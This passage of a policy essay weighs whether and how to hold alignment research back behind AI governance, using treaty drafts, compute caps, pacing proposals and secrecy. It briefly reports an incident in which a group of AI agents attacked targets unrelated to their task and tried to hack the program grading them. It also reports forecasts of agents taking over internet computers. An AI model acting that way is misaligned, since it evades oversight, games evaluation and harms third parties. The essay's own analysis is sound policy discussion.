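The critic said it would be a reason to change their mind if a narrow ability improved without a general mechanism that others could reuse. The respondent accepts that the effect on AI research is probably above zero but argues that it is small. Both should therefore accept an experiment that trains a model in the narrow skill and then measures how well it does AI research.

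Researchers could train one copy of a model on philosophical arguments and another on the same amount of unrelated material. They would test both on new conceptual problems and on AI research tasks, including choosing experiments, writing code and inventing training methods. If the philosophy copy scored 20 points higher than the other on conceptual problems but only one point higher on AI research, that would be good evidence for the respondent's view. A 15-point difference on AI research would support the critic. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on the largest difference that would count as small. They would also need to repeat the test on larger models, where narrow training may carry over further to other tasks.

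A small effect would take a lot of work to measure. If a model completes about 46% of its research tasks, detecting a ten-percentage-point improvement by the usual statistical standards takes roughly 390 tasks per copy, and detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9,700. Giving both copies the same tasks would reduce these numbers, but each task might still require hours of skilled work.

This would test only the data. To test the training method, a second team could apply it to examples of AI research instead of philosophy. If it worked equally well, companies would have good reason to copy it, even if the philosophy data did not improve their models.

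Neither side cited such an experiment. The critic relied on past techniques that had spread, and the respondent mostly on what capabilities researchers had said. If the effect were small, funders could hold back conceptual training without slowing capabilities, which would make it one of the easier parts of alignment work to sequence. But they would also hold back skills that might help people judge AI research and, Dai hopes, arrange a pause. If the effect were large, holding back the training would slow capabilities too, and companies would have a strong reason to develop it themselves.

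## Ways to hold alignment work back, or to delay its use

Governments may be able to hold alignment research back even though it overlaps with capabilities research in many places, because they often control things they can't define precisely. They do this by restricting more than they need to and then granting exceptions. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all data about making or using atomic weapons secret by default, and let a commission decide what people could safely publish. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite the Act as a precedent for a draft treaty they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

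A boundary that wide would also cover capabilities research, making the policy a general slowdown. Sequencing requires a narrower boundary or a way to keep finished alignment methods out of use.

### Keeping results private

Researchers could stop publishing their alignment work. Many people who worry about AI already think capabilities researchers should keep their findings to themselves, and the writer on the alignment trap suggested extending this to alignment and safety research. Soares wanted some interpretability work kept private because it might advance capabilities, whereas this writer's worry is that published alignment methods will help somebody build better tools of centralised control. The proposal requires no law or inspectors, only that researchers recognise their own work as a possible means of control.

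Most of the people who replied shared the worry but not the conclusion. One agreed that almost any technique for giving an AI system good values would work even better for making it follow orders, and expected the result to be a permanent dictatorship. But this commenter thought the alternative to controllable AGI was uncontrollable AGI rather than slower progress, and that uncontrollable AGI would wipe out humanity in pursuit of its own ends. Another still favoured publishing because it gives more people some control over AI, but expected the trade-off to become much tighter soon.

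A third commenter listed questions that anyone arguing for secrecy would have to answer. One was whether it is worse for people to seize power with AI than for AI to seize power for itself. The commenter leaned towards thinking a seizure by people less bad, depending on the people and the AI. Another was whether unsolved problems in getting AI to obey stop anyone from building more powerful systems. The commenter doubted it, citing the history of the field. If both answers are right, secrecy gives up protection against AI seizing power, which is the worse outcome, and does little to delay more powerful systems.

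Secrecy would also be hard to maintain, because other people can make the same discovery. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company finds a way to make models reliably obedient and keeps it secret, and that each of six rivals would need five years on average to find it alone. If their discoveries are independent and equally likely at any moment, the first rival will find the method after 5/6 of a year on average, or ten months. The last will need 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) years on average, or just over 12. Secrecy would therefore do little to delay the second discovery, but for years afterwards only a few companies would have obedient AI. That is close to the concentration of power the proposal was meant to prevent. Leaks and staff changing jobs would shorten the wait for the last rival.

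Companies also have reasons to talk about their safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practices. He wants Anthropic to publish technical safety methods so that its rivals can adopt them. A company that kept its alignment work private would lose some of its appeal to staff and customers.

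A government could impose secrecy instead. Scher and colleagues note that under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US agencies can forbid inventors from publishing or even using their inventions, and that agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for patents related to cryptography. Such an order could keep an alignment method out of products for years. But the agency that issued it would still know the method, so secrecy would not rule out what the writer on the alignment trap feared, a state with obedient machines.

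### Moving money and people

Foundations and universities could also stop paying for alignment research and spend the money on governance. The AI researcher Stephen Casper argues for a similar change of priorities in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*. He compares AI to nuclear technology, where engineers have virtually solved the technical problem: reactors reliably produce energy and bombs reliably destroy cities. People remain in danger for institutional reasons. He thinks better alignment could even make things worse by speeding up AI development and enabling more harmful misuse. He would put government capacity, transparency, accountability and disaster preparedness first.

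A funder can do this with rough labels, because it already reads applications and wrongly turning down a few projects does little damage. Some of the shift has already happened. One of Casper's critics pointed out that MIRI had moved from technical alignment to governance, and guessed that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, was steering about as many people into governance and outreach as into technical alignment.

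Foundations have limited power to hold alignment work back by withdrawing funding, because companies pay for the alignment research they need. If foundations withdrew, company teams would continue with preference training and monitoring, while theory and public demonstrations of danger would lose much of their funding. The cuts would fall mainly on the research furthest from products, which has the least effect on product releases.

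Casper also thinks it more likely than not that people are already good enough at alignment for safety. If he is right, it is too late to hold alignment work back, because companies already have the methods they need. The critic disagreed strongly, and objected to treating technical and institutional work as competitors. In research on dangerous viruses, the critic argued, some people should invent high-security laboratories and make them cheap, others should press scientists to use them, and others should argue that certain experiments shouldn't happen at all. Casper agreed that such technology should exist, and said he was addressing frontier companies and their allies, who he thinks focus on alignment more than its usefulness justifies.

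Unlike secrecy and bans, moving researchers into governance does some good even if it fails to slow alignment work. If a researcher leaves to draft legislation and a company hires a replacement, alignment work continues at the same pace, but governance has gained a worker.

Casper sees governance as a permanent struggle, as the title of his essay suggests. This is a further problem for sequencing because, on his view, the institutions will never be finished, so there will be no point at which alignment work can resume. A reader disagreed, arguing that within a few decades, systems much smarter than people will change institutions so much that most of their current problems will be obsolete. That view is no easier for supporters of sequencing, since the institutions they waited for might not survive the arrival of the AI they were meant to govern.

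### What a treaty would have to forbid

A legal ban would have to define the research it forbids. MIRI's draft, written to stop superintelligence, shows in detail how lawyers might do this. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, used in training. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors' approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of an existing model could not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

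The article on research covers only work that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify. Its examples are training methods that greatly increase capability or reduce the computation needed, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chip design and manufacturing. An international office would divide this research into controlled work, which scientists could do under supervision, and prohibited work, which they could not do, fund, teach or publish.

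Neither this article nor the one on training has a general exemption for alignment research. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for particular activities, such as "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and let them exceed the limit of 10²⁴. Either the United States or China could veto an exception. Whether an alignment project went ahead would therefore depend on its effects and on officials' decisions.

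Most of the alignment work in earlier sections would probably pass. The draft's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as inspecting its activations or monitoring its actions. The H3 design, which interpretability research helped to inspire, might fail because it was meant to train good models with less computation. Reinforcement learning that makes models better at reasoning would fail more clearly.

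A treaty like this would probably have allowed InstructGPT. Training its largest version from GPT-3 took 60 petaflop/s-days (60 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400, or about 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP), roughly half the amount at which inspectors would become involved. InstructGPT also gained little on academic tests, so the research office might well have judged that the method did not advance towards superintelligence. The treaty could therefore stop GPT-3's successors and still allow the technique that made GPT-3 into a popular product. Using the technique on larger models or training for longer would be more likely to cross the threshold.

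That suits MIRI's purpose, because one of the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt is a strong alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years. A government that suspended alignment research during the halt could not meet this condition.

To use the draft for sequencing, lawyers would have to reverse it, forbidding research that makes AI more obedient or reliable and permitting research that makes it more powerful. The ban would then cover a programmer who stops an assistant from inventing court cases or cancelling the wrong meeting. A company could evade the ban by describing this work as capabilities research. Under MIRI's version, companies would be tempted to describe capabilities research as safety research.

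Scher and colleagues would look for cheating through interviews, whistleblowers, records of where researchers work, and auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from forbidden ones. They think this is practical because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps just hundreds are critical to frontier development.

This kind of inspection works much better for a general halt than for a ban on alignment research alone. After a general halt, an inspector can see that researchers have changed jobs and that chips have stopped training new models. If only alignment research stopped, the same people would work in the same offices with the same chips, and the main outward sign of a violation would be a better product. An inspector would have to know what each researcher was trying to achieve.

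### Limits that ignore the purpose of research

A government could avoid these definitions by limiting how companies train and use AI, whatever the research is for. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, called for the means to do this in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but they wanted the ability to slow down because, they said, each company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone.

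The following week, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes several ways to slow American companies. The table lists its main proposals and two other kinds of limit, with their probable effects.

| Limit | Effect on alignment research | Effect on capability | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum size of training runs | Small delay | Delay that weakens as methods improve | Existing models stay in use |
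| All computing power goes to customers | Delay | Delay | Increase |
| Minimum share of computing power for published safety research | Speeds it up | Delay | May make later models easier to release |
| Only older models may help with AI research | Delay, unless exempt | Delay | Public may get new models first |
| Maximum level of assessed risk | Speeds it up | Delay until safe enough | Delay until safe enough |
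| Rules on who may give orders | None directly | None directly | Delay for some users and purposes |

The simplest way to stop training is to require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. An auditor would only have to check that the chips are serving people outside the company. This would stop alignment training along with all other training, which supporters of sequencing might welcome. But it would also dedicate every chip to selling existing AI, which those supporters want less of.

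In a milder version, at least 70% of computing power goes to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more than regulators and most projects involve both. It therefore proposes making companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used this share to advance capabilities would bear the whole cost but have to give the benefits to its rivals.

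The group assumes in its forecast that the 25% spent on safety will spill over, advancing capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly. Half of the remaining capability effort would then, in effect, come from safety research.

Requiring publication solves the problem of defining alignment research only when the law sets a minimum amount of it. Sequencing alignment research behind governance would require a maximum. A company that had reached its limit could call its next alignment project product development and keep the results to itself. It would lose nothing by doing so, since it would get the benefit and its rivals would not. Auditors would therefore still have to judge the purpose of the research.

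### Slowing AI's work on its successors

AI Futures Project also proposes allowing only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, to help with AI research. Auditors would have to recognise AI research but not separate alignment work from capabilities work. The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or easy to abuse. Without them, automated alignment research would slow down along with other AI research. Companies would probably release new models to the public before using them for their own AI research. The group thinks this would help society respond, though it is the opposite of holding controllable AI back from the market.

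Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the delay could grow. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) says Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

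If a new generation takes 120 days with the newest model's help, and no work gets done during the wait, a 14-day wait makes each generation take about 12% longer, a 90-day wait 75% longer, and a nine-month wait more than three times as long. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with an older model during the wait. A 14-day wait is short enough that it would mainly test whether the rule works.

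In September, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he wanted a slower pace, citing AI's growing part in building its successors and the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet.

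He proposes three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. His November essay also outlines legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

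In both essays, a slower pace is meant to help alignment catch up. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of AI agents. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. A supporter of sequencing could accept the same slowdown because it allows time to build institutions, but would dislike how Amodei wants to use that time.

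The proposal to cap risk rewards alignment even more directly. Outside assessors would estimate how much danger each company creates, and a company with better evidence of safety could advance faster. As an illustration, AI Futures Project supposes that racing at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI takes over, and that regulation could lower this to about 40% without letting China get ahead. With three companies, it puts the limit at roughly 1% a month for each, so the combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. The group admits that this is an enormous risk, since American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours. Under such a law, each improvement in safety would earn a company permission to build something more powerful, which is the connection that sequencing is supposed to break.

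### When limits on computing power wear out

A cap on training doesn't require a definition of alignment, but it works only for a time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. A run of 10²² FLOP, which MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregulated, could then match a run of 10²⁴ from the year the treaty began. Either the limits have to keep falling until they cover ordinary computers, or the treaty has to restrict research into better methods. MIRI chose the second, which brings back the problem of deciding which research to allow.

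Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also thinks that governments would find research on algorithms much harder to control than chips. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. He separates safety progress, the ability to build more capable AI safely, from capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. He argues that if survival turned out to depend on restraint, refusing to restrain AI would amount to a plan to die. He wants countries at least to "build the brakes" so that they can stop if evidence of danger gets stronger.

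Carlsmith thinks a complete halt, which he calls red-lighting, is easier to design than an arrangement under which alignment research continues and further development can be approved later. To judge whether a new system was safe, an international body might need to see algorithms that countries and companies guard closely. Exempting alignment research would therefore make a halt harder to agree on and verify.

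A complete halt would stop alignment research without anyone having to define it, which seems to help sequencing. But Carlsmith warns that unless the halt is fully effective everywhere for a long time, countries may soon need safety research and a way to approve new systems. A country that had used the halt only to build institutions would then have to align more powerful AI with old methods. A complete halt also stops capabilities research, so it is a general slowdown.

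### Release and command

In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's subjects. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits.

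None of this sets a waiting period for alignment, capability or use. An audit might delay a product if the auditor finds a fault, but the company can then pay for more alignment or control work and release it. The audits could mainly increase demand for such work. That might change if the accord becomes law, which the White House is considering, according to Open Magazine. A regulator could use the same auditors to enforce release conditions that a company can't meet just by improving its model, such as independent limits on who may command it.

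Under an older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities pauses some research and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. They resume once they have analysed the danger and taken adequate precautions. The proposal also needs no general definition of alignment research, but the pause ends when safety work succeeds, so the participants would want that work to go quickly.

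Rules about who may give orders to AI systems would address the fear behind sequencing more directly. A law could require a judge's approval before police use an AI system to search private messages, or forbid employers to use a calendar assistant to look through their staff's medical appointments. Lawmakers would only have to identify the user, the order and its purpose, without needing to know whether the assistant's obedience came from preference training or from a larger model.

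Enforcing such rules, however, requires monitoring to record the orders and alignment to make the system refuse orders from the wrong person. If people withheld both until the rules were in place, the rules would be very hard to enforce. The rules would also be least effective against a government that ignores its own courts, since it would control both the system and the records.

Governments could also speed up governance instead of holding alignment back. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts the slowness of lawmakers with the progress of AI models, which took only about four years to go from barely being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Suppose that a legislature needs five years to set up a competent regulator, and reliable alignment is three years away. Sequencing would then hold alignment back for two years. If the legislature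 could finish in three years, no delay would be needed. Better preparation, including the tools that the July signatories requested, could shorten the delay even if it did not eliminate it.

### China, competition law and a few powerful companies

One objection to limiting only American companies is that China would catch up. Estimates of how long that would take vary. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months. AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months in 2026, but thought China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. On this view, slowing American companies slows Chinese ones too, and the United States could speed up again if its lead became too small.

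This defence works less well for sequencing. If American companies held back only alignment work, they would still produce capable models for Chinese companies to copy. China would have fewer American alignment methods to copy, but it could develop its own, and its systems would then be more dependable than American ones. An American government that feared this would be under pressure to end the policy early.

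An international agreement would remove some of the pressure, but it needs trust. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and whether Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a proposed pause that would start only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and others could verify that they had, and infers that both the United States and China would have to take part. Inspectors can look for large data centres and count chips, but they would find it far harder to verify that a rival had stopped making its models more obedient.

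Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. An agreement to withhold alignment work would probably be harder to defend than one to limit dangerous capabilities, because the companies would be promising not to make their products more reliable. In 1969 the US government sued the main American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. A law imposing the delay on everyone would avoid this problem, but legislators would have to defend it to voters whose AI products were less safe as a result.

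Critics also ask who would gain power from a slower pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. If the leading companies set the pace together, they could protect their own position as well as the public.

Governments could also abuse the power to slow AI. AI Futures Project prefers fixed shares of computing power on this point because they apply equally to every company, whereas an official who dislikes a company could influence an estimate of its risk. Carlsmith worries that international restraint would centralise AI development, especially if it made room for alignment research. Scher and colleagues admit that a repressive government could misuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but they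 consider the present course worse because a private company might build an aligned superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it.

Holding back finished alignment methods would create its own concentration of power. Somebody would have to examine each method to decide whether to withhold it, and the company that invented it would still know how it worked. Those few people could use the method to make AI obedient while everyone else waited for permission. Outsiders would need a way to check that those people were not already using it.
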